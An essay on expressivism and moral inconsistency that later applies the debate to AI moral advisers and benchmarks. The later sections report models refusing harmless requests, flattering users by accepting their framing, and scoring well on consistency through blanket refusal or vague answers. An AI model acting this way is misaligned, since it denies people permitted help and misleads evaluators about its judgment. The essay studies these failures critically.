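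Dissent alone would be too weak to capture "not wrong". If Alice says that X or Y will win an election, Bob can answer "No! X or Y or Z will win" without claiming that X and Y will both lose. He only refuses to accept what Alice said, and he may accept it if he hears that Z has dropped out. Incurvati and Schlöder therefore add a third answer, "Perhaps!", and use it to define "might". Someone who thinks that murdering is not wrong dissents even from "murdering might be wrong", so new information alone won't change their mind. The third answer also lets Incurvati and Schlöder distinguish "might be wrong" from "is wrong", which Schroeder's theory could not do.

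One can ask what it is to assent to the claim that murdering is wrong, if not simply to believe it. Incurvati and Schlöder explain the claim's meaning by the inferences it permits, and they count their theory's compatibility with moral realism as an advantage. For someone who became an expressivist to do without moral facts, the theory removes an objection to expressivism but provides no argument for it.

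### What remains open

None of these objections shows that expressivists can't explain why "wrong" and "not wrong" are inconsistent. The proposals that still seem workable have different costs:

| Proposal | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Accepting incompatible norms | Assumes that accepting norms works like belief |
| Being for | Turns ordinary belief into a kind of being for, and has trouble with "might" |
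| Disapproval and tolerance, with logic as a matter of sentences | Still needs rules that say which attitudes complex sentences express |
| The sidestep | Gives a reason to accept the inconsistency but no explanation of it |
| Inferential expressivism | Takes the conflict between assent and dissent as basic, and is neutral about moral facts |

The "being for" account explains the most from a single assumption, but few people will revise their theory of belief to keep a theory of "wrong". Inferential expressivism seems the better option. It leaves one conflict unexplained, but so does realism, since realists also have to say why it is a fault to believe a contradiction but not to wonder about both sides.

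## Why inconsistent attitudes are a defect if they are not false beliefs

Even if expressivists can explain why "Karl did wrong" and "Karl did not do wrong" are inconsistent, they still have to say what is wrong with a judge who accepts both. A realist can say that one of the judge's beliefs must be false. On the expressivist account, the judge just has two attitudes to what Karl did, and people often have mixed attitudes without this being a defect.

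An example in Eriksson (2022), *Disagreement and inconsistency*, shows that inconsistency between sentences and inconsistency in a person's attitudes need separate explanations. Jack believes that grass is green and says so. Julia says that grass is not green, but only supposes it for the sake of argument. Their sentences are inconsistent, but their states of mind don't conflict, since Julia could believe that grass is green while supposing that it isn't. Likewise, a judge who is sure that Karl did wrong can say "Karl did not do wrong" just to see what would follow.

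Eriksson concludes that expressivists can't explain why sentences are inconsistent by pointing to a conflict between the states of mind they express, because inconsistent sentences don't always express conflicting states. Nor can expressivists say that two sentences are inconsistent if they *can* express conflicting states. People can use "I believe that grass is green" to express the belief that grass is green, which conflicts with the belief that grass is not green, but "I believe that grass is green" is consistent with "Grass is not green".

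### Ambivalence

An account of what is wrong with someone who makes inconsistent moral judgments must not also condemn people whose conflicting attitudes are acceptable. Baker and Woods open their paper with two lines by the Roman poet Catullus, who writes that he hates and loves, doesn't know why, and is tormented by it. He is unhappy, but it is hard to see what mistake he has made. Shiller, in *A Primitive Solution to the Negation Problem*, gives a more everyday example of conflicting attitudes that seem quite reasonable, in which someone fears missing an important talk they are due to give and also fears getting there and having to give it.

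Many mixed feelings are directed at different aspects of the same thing. Baker and Woods mention people who like Thai food for being spicy and dislike it for being painful, even though the pain may be part of the spiciness. They find fault only with someone who likes and dislikes the same thing in the same respect, or all things considered. By this standard, Catullus has done nothing wrong if he loves someone for one quality and hates them for another. An account of inconsistent attitudes should explain why conflicting overall verdicts are a fault when these mixed feelings are not, and why fearing both possible outcomes is not a fault either.

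### A fractured sensibility

Simon Blackburn proposed an answer in 1984 while trying to explain why Geach's argument about lying is valid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embedding Problem Response Strategies*, Blackburn took "If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong" to express approval of a pattern in which disapproval of lying should be followed by disapproval of getting him to lie. Someone who approves of this pattern and disapproves of lying, but has nothing against getting their brother to lie, has attitudes that clash. In Blackburn's words, this person has "a fractured sensibility which cannot itself be an object of approval". Schroeder considers this one of the most interesting early attempts to explain complex moral sentences, but long believed it faced a fatal problem.

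This account leaves much about the person's fault unexplained. Perhaps somebody could approve of a fractured sensibility, for example because they find consistency dull. And if the fault is that the person approves of one pattern of attitudes but has another, the account explains one conflict between attitudes by a second. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, the combination is irrational because it goes against the purposes of moral discourse. That is more promising, but this explanation depends on what moral attitudes are for.

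### Attitudes that undo one another

Baker and Woods sketch an account of this kind, based on the work of David Velleman. Attitudes have jobs, and some combinations prevent them from doing those jobs. Beliefs are supposed to represent the world, and contradictory beliefs are certain to misrepresent it. Preferences are supposed to direct choice. Take the diner who prefers pizza to soup, soup to salad and salad to pizza. She starts with a salad and €10, and will pay €1 to exchange any dish for one she prefers:

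| Trade | Gives up | Gets | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Salad and €1 | Soup | €9 |
| 2 | Soup and €1 | Pizza | €8 |
| 3 | Pizza and €1 | Salad | €7 |

Each trade undoes the result of an earlier one, so she has paid €3 to end up with the salad she started with. By her own preferences, she should now make the same trades again.

In practice she would probably notice and stop trading, and few people meet a waiter who would exploit them this way. But the lost money is only a symptom of a problem she has even if nobody offers her a trade. She can't choose from a menu with all three dishes, because whichever she picks, there is another she would rather have.

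Moral attitudes can defeat one another in a similar way. Eriksson quotes a later book by Gibbard in which tolerating an option means treating it as eligible for choice, and disapproving of it means treating it as ineligible. Someone who both tolerates and disapproves of staying in bed on Saturday has not settled whether it is eligible.

This account handles ambivalence well. If fear's function is to alert people to dangers, both of the nervous speaker's fears can serve it, since one gets her to the station early and the other makes her rehearse. Liking the taste of a curry and disliking the pain are also compatible, because neither settles whether to order it, and she can weigh one against the other. But an overall liking and an overall dislike are both supposed to settle that question, and they do so in opposite ways. Baker and Woods add that likes and dislikes also guide group decisions,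 such as what to have for dinner, and a friend who both likes and dislikes curry, all things considered, doesn't help the group decide.

The title of Björnsson (2001), *Why Emotivists Love Inconsistency*, suggests that inconsistency matters even to emotivists, who take moral claims to express feelings or to influence other people's. Emotivists can argue that if moral opinions are themselves motives, a conflict between them is a conflict about what to do. Someone with contradictory beliefs about a Roman emperor's birthday may never suffer for it, but someone moved both to keep a promise and to break it can't act on both motives. This argument also covers ordinary temptation, though, so emotivists still need to distinguish a settled moral opinion from a passing wish.

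A further difficulty is that defeating an attitude's function isn't always a fault. Perhaps the function of our taste for sweet things was to get our ancestors to eat ripe fruit. Someone who satisfies that taste with artificial sweetener defeats its function but isn't being irrational. The account therefore has to appeal to functions that people have reason to care about. People usually have reason to care about the functions of their preferences and moral attitudes, since they want to be able to make decisions and act on them.

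### What the person thinks

Baker and Woods take their other explanation from Donald Davidson, who thought that we understand people by finding a sensible pattern in their attitudes. Suppose Steve is certain that the United States had a first president, strongly doubts that it was George Washington, and also strongly doubts that it was anyone else. There seems to be no answer to who Steve thinks it was, just as there is no answer to what the diner most wants to eat.

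Ordinary ambivalence passes this test too. When people hear that someone both likes and dislikes a colleague, they assume the person likes one thing about the colleague and dislikes another, or changes their mind from day to day. They look for such a reading because it is so hard to understand how someone could like and dislike the same thing at the same time, whereas they can understand the nervous speaker without any reinterpretation.

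But being hard to understand isn't a fault in itself. Davidson's explanation also implies that people with contradictory attitudes aren't clear cases of having either one. If so, a judge who says both that Karl did wrong and that he didn't has failed to reach a verdict rather than reached two, while talking as if the matter were settled. That may be right, and it explains why others can't rely on what the judge says, though it makes the fault look more like a missing verdict than a conflict between verdicts.

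Baker and Woods disagree about which of the two explanations is better. As a sensible precaution, they treat a conflict as a fault only when both apply. They think both also apply to contradictory beliefs.

### Disagreeing with oneself

In *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, Gibbard (2007) explains inconsistency as disagreement with oneself. On his account, to believe an act is okay is to rule out preferring any alternative. If Karl thinks that staying in bed is okay, he has ruled out preferring to get up. If he also thinks that he ought to get up, he has that preference anyway. He then disagrees with himself about what to do, just as two people would if each held one of these attitudes.

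Comparing conflict within a person to disagreement between two people works better for some attitudes than for others. Eriksson points out that rival football fans who hope for opposite results don't obviously disagree, yet one fan who hopes that each side will win seems muddled. Similarly, if Jack wants just one car, a red one, and Julia wants just one car, a blue one, they have nothing to argue about, but one person with both desires has a problem. So disagreement between people can't be the whole explanation of conflict within a person. The idea that attitudes have functions explains these cases better, because a desire for a car is supposed to guide only its owner's shopping, so the two desires conflict only when the same person has both.

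Disagreement matters more for moral judgments because people use them to coordinate their feelings. On Gibbard's view, to think an act wrong is roughly to think that it warrants resentment from others and guilt in the person who did it. Someone who resents you for taking the last piece of cake may reflect that you had as much right to it as they did, and the resentment may fade. If it doesn't and they complain, other people may correct them. Gibbard compares such judgments to plans for what to feel, though he admits that this sounds artificial because people can't choose their feelings. If the judge tells Karl's friend both that resentment is warranted and that it isn't, the friend can't use the judgment to guide their feelings.

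This need for coordination depends on what people are like. Lenman (2009), in *The Politics of the Self*, imagines solitary creatures, the Anchorites, who never meet and so have no use for shared norms. He then imagines Super-Anchorites, who float among plentiful plankton and don't even care about their own past or future, so they don't need stable values either. Human beings need both shared norms and stable values because they live with other people and with the results of their own earlier decisions.

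Lenman borrows another example from G. K. Chesterton. A man who wants a blue world and paints one blade of grass a day will make slow progress, but if he changes his favourite colour every day he will make none. Lenman says that a man who keeps changing his favourite colour "isn't necessarily bad at logic" but is "bad at living."

That seems right about changes over time, but people also call attitudes inconsistent when they conflict at a single moment. A Super-Anchorite still has to eat this mouthful of plankton or leave it. If it is decidedly both for and against eating the plankton, its attitudes fail to direct what it does now, however little it cares about tomorrow. Any creature that acts on its attitudes therefore needs some consistency at a given moment, though only creatures with longer plans need their attitudes to stay the same.

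### Logical mistakes and practical failings

All these explanations make inconsistency a practical problem, and critics have long complained that this is the wrong kind of problem. G. F. Schueler and Crispin Wright objected in 1988 that Blackburn had confused moral failings with logical ones. Imagine a father who disapproves of lying, approves of extending that disapproval to getting others to lie, and feels nothing when he has his son falsely tell a caller that his father is out. He may be guilty of hypocrisy, which is a defect of character. But someone who accepts both of Geach's premises and denies the conclusion seems to have made a mistake in reasoning, whatever their character. Nick Zangwill made a similar point about people who cheer and boo the same thing. They may be in a practical muddle, but saying so "is not a logical evaluation" (quoted in Baker and Woods).

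On one quick version of the objection, only things that can be true or false can stand in logical relations. This is probably too quick, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because of R. M. Hare's point about commands. "If it is raining, take an umbrella" and "It is raining" seem to lead to "Take an umbrella" much as statements lead to a conclusion, although a command is neither true nor false. Critics can accept this and still deny that the logic of commands consists in anyone being confused.

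Expressivists have a better reply if they distinguish inconsistency between sentences from conflict between a person's attitudes. On Baker and Woods's account, logic applies to sentences, and reasoning is illogical when the argument that would express it is invalid. So a person who accepts Geach's premises and denies his conclusion has asserted logically inconsistent sentences and also has conflicting attitudes. The logical mistake and the conflict occur together, and expressivists don't have to reduce either to the other.

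The same distinction applies to ordinary belief. If a man believes both that it is raining and that it isn't, the contradiction is between the things he believes. Calling him irrational is an evaluation of the man, and it doesn't follow from logic alone. The same two things would contradict each other if he merely supposed one and believed the other, and that wouldn't make him irrational. The critics are therefore right that his fault isn't strictly a logical one, but that is as true for realists as it is for expressivists.

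Expressivists still have to explain what kind of claim it is to say that people *should not* have conflicting attitudes. If it reports a fact about rationality, they have accepted one of the normative facts they wanted to do without. Shiller answers for those who are expressivists about all norms, including norms of belief. He divides the conflict between disapproval and tolerance into two parts. The descriptive part is that people tend not to have both attitudes at once, and when they do, they feel a tension that makes them reconsider. The normative part is that they *should not* have both and *should* feel the tension.

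Shiller thinks that neither the behaviour nor the norm needs a deep explanation. Tolerance and disapproval presumably interfere with each other because of something in the brain, and attitudes that never interfered wouldn't count as tolerance and disapproval. The norm against having both is primitive, meaning that no further reason supports it. Most normative theories stop explaining at some point, and he suggests that expressivists stop at this norm. Accepting it is itself an attitude against having both.

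Critics will object that each more complex kind of moral judgment needs its own norms, so there will be infinitely many norms. Shiller replies that expressivism is a psychological theory, and that an untidy set of norms is no evidence against such a theory. He adapts this reply from an argument by Alex Barber. If a researcher found strong evidence that dogs lack the brain structures needed for consciousness, the feeling that it is wrong to cut them up alive would not be evidence against this finding.

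Shiller concedes that this ends in a stalemate, because realists will say that he hasn't explained the genuine norms and expressivists will say that there is nothing more to explain. His view also has a weakness unrelated to realism. A primitive norm can forbid combining disapproval with tolerance and allow people to fear both outcomes, but it doesn't explain why the two cases differ. The idea that attitudes have functions does explain this, and expressivists can combine it with Shiller's view. They can condemn conflicting attitudes in their own voice, as he suggests, and give as their reason that people with such attitudes can't settle what to do or tell others what to expect. This won't persuade someone who doesn't care about either, but a realist's appeal to a fact about rationality won't persuade that person either.

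### The consistent fanatic

If inconsistency is bad because it prevents people from deciding and coordinating, a fanatic may avoid this defect. The ideally coherent Caligula knows what he wants, acts on it effectively and makes himself perfectly clear. An expressivist can't find a conflict in his attitudes, because he is coherent by hypothesis.

She can condemn him without one. She can say that torturing people is vile and that Caligula ought to stop, speaking as someone who cares about the people he tortures. Lenman explains that when he condemns an awful character who has achieved perfect unity, he is expressing his actual values. Unity is only one of these, and hateful outlooks are hateful because they leave out the others.

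An expressivist, unlike Street, needn't accept that this Caligula has most reason to torture people. Her claim about what he has most reason to do is, on her view, another of her own normative judgments. If such judgments are plans, as Gibbard proposes, she is deciding what to do in Caligula's position, and she can decide against torture there too.

Caligula can express his own attitudes just as firmly as the expressivist expresses hers. She can't show him that he has failed by his own standards, and some people will feel that without this her condemnation is only one more opinion. But realists can't show him that either. They can add that his opinion conflicts with a moral fact, and he will deny that it is a fact. Expressivists, however, can't explain why she is right and he is wrong without relying on moral views. Lenman observes that every community has a few psychopaths and crooks who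 won't cooperate, and says that dealing with them is the job of the police.

The same reasoning applies within a single life. Lenman describes Derek, who falls into neo-Nazi politics as a teenager and later begins to see that the ideology is hateful nonsense. Derek wonders whether he should stick with it anyway to keep his life consistent. Lenman calls this thought stupid. People who keep changing their commitments won't achieve much, but someone whose commitment is wrong should still give it up.

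The young Derek would have despised the older one. Lenman thinks the older Derek can dismiss this because his younger self was being unreasonable. That judgment relies on the older Derek's present values, and the younger Derek could have used his own values to dismiss the older one. Lenman accepts this, and compares moral reflection to repairing a boat at sea, where the sailors have to stand on some planks while they replace others. The comparison is fair, but it also applies to someone moving in the opposite direction, from decency to fanaticism. We have to make a moral judgment about where each person is heading to say that Derek is repairing the boat and the other is wrecking it.

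Inconsistency can even make a bad person better than he would otherwise be. Suppose that Derek, at seventeen, finds a man his friends have beaten up and hides him from them, although everything Derek believes implies that he should hand the man over. Derek's attitudes conflict, and he may be unable to explain himself. An expressivist can say that Derek would have been more consistent but a worse person if he had handed the man over.

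She can say something similar about the judge who condemned Dora and excused Karl. If she cares about people being able to rely on promises, she will want the judge to resolve the inconsistency by condemning both. She will prefer this because of what she thinks of broken promises.

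## Whether a more consistent AI judge is a better judge

Some philosophers have hoped that a machine could judge more consistently than people do. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, propose software that would take a person's own moral principles, gather the relevant facts and recommend what to do. It would tell someone who cares about animals which restaurant to choose, and someone who cares about the environment which bin to use for a paper cup. Their model is Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact, can hold them all in mind at once, has no personal stake or passions, and is consistent. People fall well short of this ideal. For example, outbreaks of plague in Zaire and India in the 1990s led to military quarantines, but HIV, tuberculosis and malaria did not,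 although they cause more illness and death.

By "consistent", Giubilini and Savulescu mean that the adviser gives the same output whenever it has the same principles, the same relevant facts and the same type of request. A faulty calculator that always gave the same wrong answer could meet this condition. They accept that the adviser would apply a psychopath's principles as well as a saint's, so they would add filters, such as a ban on advising anyone to kill or steal. Those filters, not its consistency, would keep the adviser's advice decent. According to *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, theorists still expect such advisers to be more consistent, impartial and rational than human ones, though critics object that moral values aren't stable enough for this.

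### Two judges

Suppose two AI judges answer yes-or-no moral questions, each of which has a correct answer. Judge A gives the same verdict on a case every time and is wrong on 20% of cases. Judge B has an 85% chance of being right on each run, whatever the case, and its runs are independent. Two runs of B on the same case disagree when exactly one of them is right, which has a probability of

2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 25.5%

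B therefore contradicts itself about a quarter of the time, and A never does. Yet over 1,000 cases A makes 200 mistakes and B makes about 150. A developer can also run B five times and report the majority verdict, which is right with a probability of

0.85⁵ + 5(0.85⁴)(0.15) + 10(0.85³)(0.15²) ≈ 0.973

That leaves about 27 mistakes. Running A five times changes nothing.

The benefit of voting depends heavily on the assumption that B is equally reliable on every case. A real model probably gets some cases wrong on nearly every run, because all its runs share the same training. Here are four ways for B to be right 85% of the time overall:

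| B's chance of being right | Two runs disagree | Majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|
| 85% on every case | 25.5% | 97% |
| 94.4% on nine-tenths of cases, zero on the rest | 9% | 90% |
| 100% on three-quarters of cases, 40% on the rest | 12% | 83% |
| 100% on 85% of cases, zero on the rest | 0% | 85% |

In the third row, voting makes B slightly less accurate, because the majority is usually wrong on the hard cases. In the last row, B is as consistent as A, and voting doesn't help. A single run of B is equally accurate in all four rows, so you can't tell how often B is wrong from how often it contradicts itself. Even without voting, B is more accurate than A in every row.

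In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar considers a model whose answers vary from run to run but converge on a clear result over many runs. He asks whether the variation makes the model incompetent or whether the result of all the runs is its true answer. For users, this depends on what they receive. Someone who gets a single run is dealing with the 85% judge, however good the majority verdict would have been.

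Lazar also separates three virtues that people tend to call consistency. A judge is *consistent* if the same input always produces the same output, *robust* if irrelevant changes to the input make no difference, and *coherent* if its verdicts on different cases make sense together. Judge A is sure to have only the first, so it might condemn Dora and excuse Karl every time anyone asks.

### Right by whose standard

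For a realist, B is the better judge because more of its verdicts are true. But an evaluator with no answer key can't see this. The conflicts among B's verdicts show that B is right at most 87% of the time. A's verdicts never conflict, so nothing in its record sets a limit below 100%. An evaluator who has only this evidence and chooses the more consistent judge will choose the worse one.

Klincewicz and Frank (2018), in *Making Metaethics Work for AI*, compare an AI adviser built on realist assumptions to a "moral microscope" that might reveal moral facts people had missed. They worry that when its advice conflicts with ordinary moral norms, people have no agreed way to tell a discovery from a malfunction. Checking whether the adviser gives the same answer again won't help, since a faulty adviser can repeat the same error every time.

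They compare an anti-realist adviser to an "automated food critic", whose opinions are matters of taste and might even contradict each other, and wonder why anyone would build one. They add that without mind-independent moral facts, little distinguishes a moral belief from a bias. Constructivists and expressivists can reject that second claim. On Street's account, Alex the smoker can be mistaken by the standards of his own values, and expressivists can condemn a bias as firmly as they condemn anything else.

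In *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025), LaCroix and Luccioni make a similar argument about benchmarks. A benchmark compares a model's answers with the right ones, so a benchmark for ethics presupposes moral facts. If there are none, they argue, the score measures only something like agreement with the people who supplied the answers. One of their examples is the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. Following the average response wouldn't make a car's choices right.

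They are right about the survey but go too far in concluding that ethics can't be benchmarked if realism is false. Scanlon's constructivism allows for correct answers without realism, since principles that nobody could reasonably reject either forbid an act or don't. The claim that A is wrong on 20% of cases therefore makes sense on all three accounts, though an expressivist needs moral views of her own before she can count A's mistakes.

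On Street's account, a good adviser may have to give different people different answers. Suppose Alex and a friend both ask whether they have most reason to stop smoking. Alex values his health, but his friend values nothing that smoking threatens. An adviser that tells both to stop is wrong about the friend. An adviser that follows each person's values, as Giubilini and Savulescu's is meant to, is right about both. However, an evaluator who compares only the verdicts will think it inconsistent.

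B's variation can't be justified that way, because a random draw doesn't follow anyone's values. It introduces error except where the standpoint leaves a question open, as Street's may with the soup and the salad. On those questions, A's steady answer is no more correct than B's changing ones.

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that models should not be scored against a single right answer, since reasonable people often disagree. They surveyed 69 evaluations of language models' moral abilities from 2020 to 2025. Three-quarters compared the models' judgments with a reference answer, 41% tested consistency, and only 15% tested whether verdicts were reasonable. Their call for more tests of reasonableness and consistency suits a constructivist who thinks the right procedure allows a range of answers. But if both verdicts on a case are reasonable, the reason to prefer the more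 consistent judge is that it treats people alike, not that it is right more often.

### Whether a model has attitudes that could conflict

Expressivists think inconsistency is a defect because conflicting attitudes can't settle what to do or feel. This reason may not apply to a language model. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that if moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models don't have it.

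Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, argues that the difficulty extends beyond expressivism. A future AI system might reason about morality and act on its conclusions without having emotions or desires, so theories on which moral judgments express those states would not fit it. But it might not have beliefs in the human sense either, which is a difficulty for the view that moral judgments express beliefs. If a model has none of these states, its sentences can still contradict each other, but there may be no mind in conflict.

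Gibbard's version of expressivism seems to apply best to AI, because planning is easier to attribute to a machine than disapproval. Suppose an AI agent handles refunds for a shop. If its internal state both rules out refunding Karl and leaves that option open, the agent has not settled what to do, whether or not it feels anything. The case is less clear for a chatbot that only gives advice, and two separate runs may not share any state that could be in conflict.

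An expressivist can also consider the attitudes users end up with. Nokhiz and colleagues cite an experiment in which ChatGPT's inconsistent advice on dilemmas like the trolley problem shifted people's judgments more than they realized. If Dora and her friend consult B separately, one may come away thinking that resentment is warranted and the other that it isn't. A would give them the same view, which is useful for living together. But if the expressivist is the one counting A's mistakes, she thinks that in a fifth of cases people should not hold the view A gives them.

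Lu proposes three conditions for an AI system to have an ethics of its own. It must work out its own moral principles, intend to act on them, and revise them when it detects inconsistencies. Lu thinks that current language models fail, partly because they produce moral judgments by predicting the next token. That is a weak reason, because it describes how a model produces text, not what the model can work out. The third condition is still a useful test for Judge A. A always gives the same verdict on the same input, but a message pointing out that it treated Dora and Karl differently is a new input, so A is merely rigid if it still doesn't reconsider.

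### A model that became more consistent

In a study at Google DeepMind, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tested the plausible idea that a model that learns to argue well about moral questions will also judge them better. A large model extracted 185 dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A logic program then kept the 156 in which it was possible to fulfil either of two duties but not both. (The program treated every duty as absolute, so it couldn't tell a true dilemma from a case where one duty overrides the other.)

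A much smaller model, Gemma-4 4B, argued each dilemma from five ethical perspectives, such as Kantian ethics and care ethics. It wrote eight answers to each prompt, then judged which answer in every pair was better argued. It judged each pair in both orders, and the pair counted as a draw if the model's preference changed with the order. Training rewarded the answers that won.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then tested the model on material it had not trained on. They also tried a cheaper method on the original model, which was to put four worked examples, chosen for the purpose, into the prompt:

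| Measure | Original model | After training | Original model with four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Sides with the narrator whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | not comparable |

The first row covers 680 ambiguous scenarios, the next two cover 1,391 posts from people asking for advice, and the last covers 709 fables. Training halved the effect of order. The model also recognised ambiguity slightly more often than before, so the improvement didn't come from overlooking moral conflict. Its answers became blunter, with "must" and "should" more common, "because" and "though" less common, and indirect replies falling from 25.5% to 6.2%. The model still sided with narrators almost as often as before, and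 it accepted users' framing more often and did worse on the fables.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to use the easiest premise, which is whatever the user has just said. They haven't tested whether the two tendencies grow together during training, but the results with examples in the prompt fit this explanation. Even four random examples cut order flips to 4.3%, and with them the model accepted the user's framing in 81.4% of its replies.

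The evidence that training worsened the model's judgment is weaker than the evidence that it failed to improve it. The increase in accepted framing is small, and the model scored its own replies. A larger model that scored the same replies also found an increase, but from 54.3% to 58.6%, so the two models differ in what they count as accepting a framing. The fall on the fables is about three points. The researchers trained only one small model, once per setup, although two variants of the training produced the same split between consistency and the other measures.

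The gain in consistency also did not extend to arguments written by people. Swapping the order of two such arguments changed the trained model's preference in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training.

### What the three accounts make of the result

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues call the first measure in the table consistency and the other three validity, meaning whether a judgment withstands the user's premises and matches the reference answer. But the second looks more like another test of consistency. If a model takes Dora's side when she describes the quarrel and her friend's side when the friend does, its verdicts conflict, provided that both versions contain the same relevant facts. For a realist, a 44% rate of such conflicts means that at most 78% of the model's verdicts on these posts can be right. Training therefore reduced one kind of inconsistency but barely changed a more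 serious kind.

An expressivist would object that a model that sides with each friend against the other encourages them to resent each other. Scanlon could say that no single principle supports both verdicts. Only Street's account leaves some room for both, because each friend may have had most reason, given their own values, to act as they did. But people who post about a quarrel usually want to know who was at fault, rather than what each person had most reason to do.

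The three accounts differ more over the user's framing. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark makes a normative assumption when it counts accepting that framing as a failure. Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser would be designed to accept the user's principles, and on Street's account the answer follows from the person's own values. But neither view requires accepting false factual premises, or a passing wish that conflicts with the user's deeper values. A fairer measure would distinguish accepting these from accepting the user's values.

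Scoring a model on fables does not require realism, even though each fable has a single correct answer. The task is to identify the moral of the story, and someone can do that while thinking the moral is a bad one. A lower score suggests that the model understands stories less well, which is a drawback in a judge whichever account of moral judgment is correct. None of the three measures of validity therefore requires realism.

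### Cheap ways to look consistent

A judge can achieve a low flip rate without judging well, and each shortcut needs its own check:

| Shortcut | Check |
|---|---|
| Apply a rigid rule | Include cases where the rule gives a clearly bad answer |
| Refuse to answer | Mix requests the judge should help with and requests it should refuse |
| Stay vague | Ask about clear cases, and supply whatever fact the answer "depends on" |
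| Ignore relevant facts | Change a fact that matters and see whether the verdict follows |

A judge that condemns every broken promise would wrongly condemn Eva, who broke a promise so that she could help a man who had collapsed. Developers may sometimes choose such rigidity deliberately. Giubilini and Savulescu admit that their ban on advice to kill or steal would make the adviser unreliable when killing or stealing is justified, such as stealing to save someone from starvation. They accept this because such cases are rare, provided that users know about the limit.

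Lazar describes a study with Cameron Pattison and Lorenzo Manuali that tested whether models would help people get around rules that were unjust, illegitimate or absurd. The study also included control cases in which a model would be right to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in both kinds of case. xAI's Grok helped with the harmless requests but also with many of the harmful ones. Claude and Gemini were better at telling the two kinds apart. A test that only counted changes in verdict would rate GPT and Grok highly, although neither was distinguishing between good and bad reasons to refuse.

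Vagueness can improve a consistency score in the same way, because a model that always answers "it depends" never contradicts itself. In the DeepMind study, the original model called 5 of 587 clear-cut scenarios irresolvable. The version least affected by order, which had the four chosen examples in its prompt, called 32 of them irresolvable.

Lazar and two colleagues tested whether models respond to relevant facts by writing "ladders" of seven statements, each offering more of whatever made the previous one worth choosing. In a ladder about saving lives, for example, each rung would save more lives. A model then chose between each rung and an unrelated alternative, 20 times per pair. Its preference for the statement should grow stronger at each rung, but would show no trend if the model ignored the quantity. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence on this test, compared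 with 10% for a model that had not yet been trained to be an assistant.

This check matters because it can catch a judge that reaches acceptable verdicts for bad reasons. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas et al., *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral *performance*, producing appropriate outputs, from moral *competence*, producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. A will probably excuse Eva if it condemns Karl because he broke his promise out of laziness, but probably not if it condemns him because the story contains the word "promise". Both versions of A could score the same on a test made up of cases like Karl's.

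### One mistake a million times

A popular AI model can repeat one mistake to millions of people, far more than come before a human judge. Suppose a million users each ask about a case exactly like Karl's. If it is one of the 20% of cases that A gets wrong, all of them receive the wrong verdict, and otherwise none do. B, which is right 85% of the time on every case, misleads very close to 150,000 of them. Before anyone knows which cases A gets wrong, the expected number of misled users is 200,000 for A and 150,000 for B.

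If all wrong verdicts do equal harm, only the expected number of wrong verdicts matters, and B is better. The harm may be roughly equal when it is a lost friendship. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues cite research in which a single exchange with a flattering model made people less willing to repair a conflict, and that harm mostly affects the people in the conflict.

Some harms are worse when everyone hears the same mistake, because it may then become the accepted view. Klincewicz and Frank warn that an adviser built on anti-realist assumptions is likely to entrench the values of the time and place that produced it. Repetition also makes a mistake look well supported. If five members of a hospital ethics committee consult A separately, they may take its identical answers as confirmation, although they have heard one opinion five times. If B gave all five the same answer, the odds that the answer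 was right would be more than 5,000 to 1, assuming even odds at the start, independent runs and equal reliability on every case.

Consistent mistakes can also fall on the same people every time. If A misjudges anyone who tells their story badly, those people will lose whenever they ask, while B's random errors are spread among everyone.

Arbitrary variation does a different kind of harm, because it is unfair to Karl if the shop's AI agent refunds Dora and not him for the same fault. Institutions that hand out money, punishment or medical care therefore have a reason to prefer A that private advisers mostly lack. But this reason doesn't justify accepting any number of mistakes, because Karl gains little from being treated the same as 200,000 other people whom the agent has wrongly refused.

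A's mistakes are easier to correct once someone has found them. Anyone can reproduce them, and a single change to the model may fix them for every user. But users won't discover them by comparing answers, because the answers always match. B's users will often notice that they got different answers, which gives them a reason to ask which one was right.
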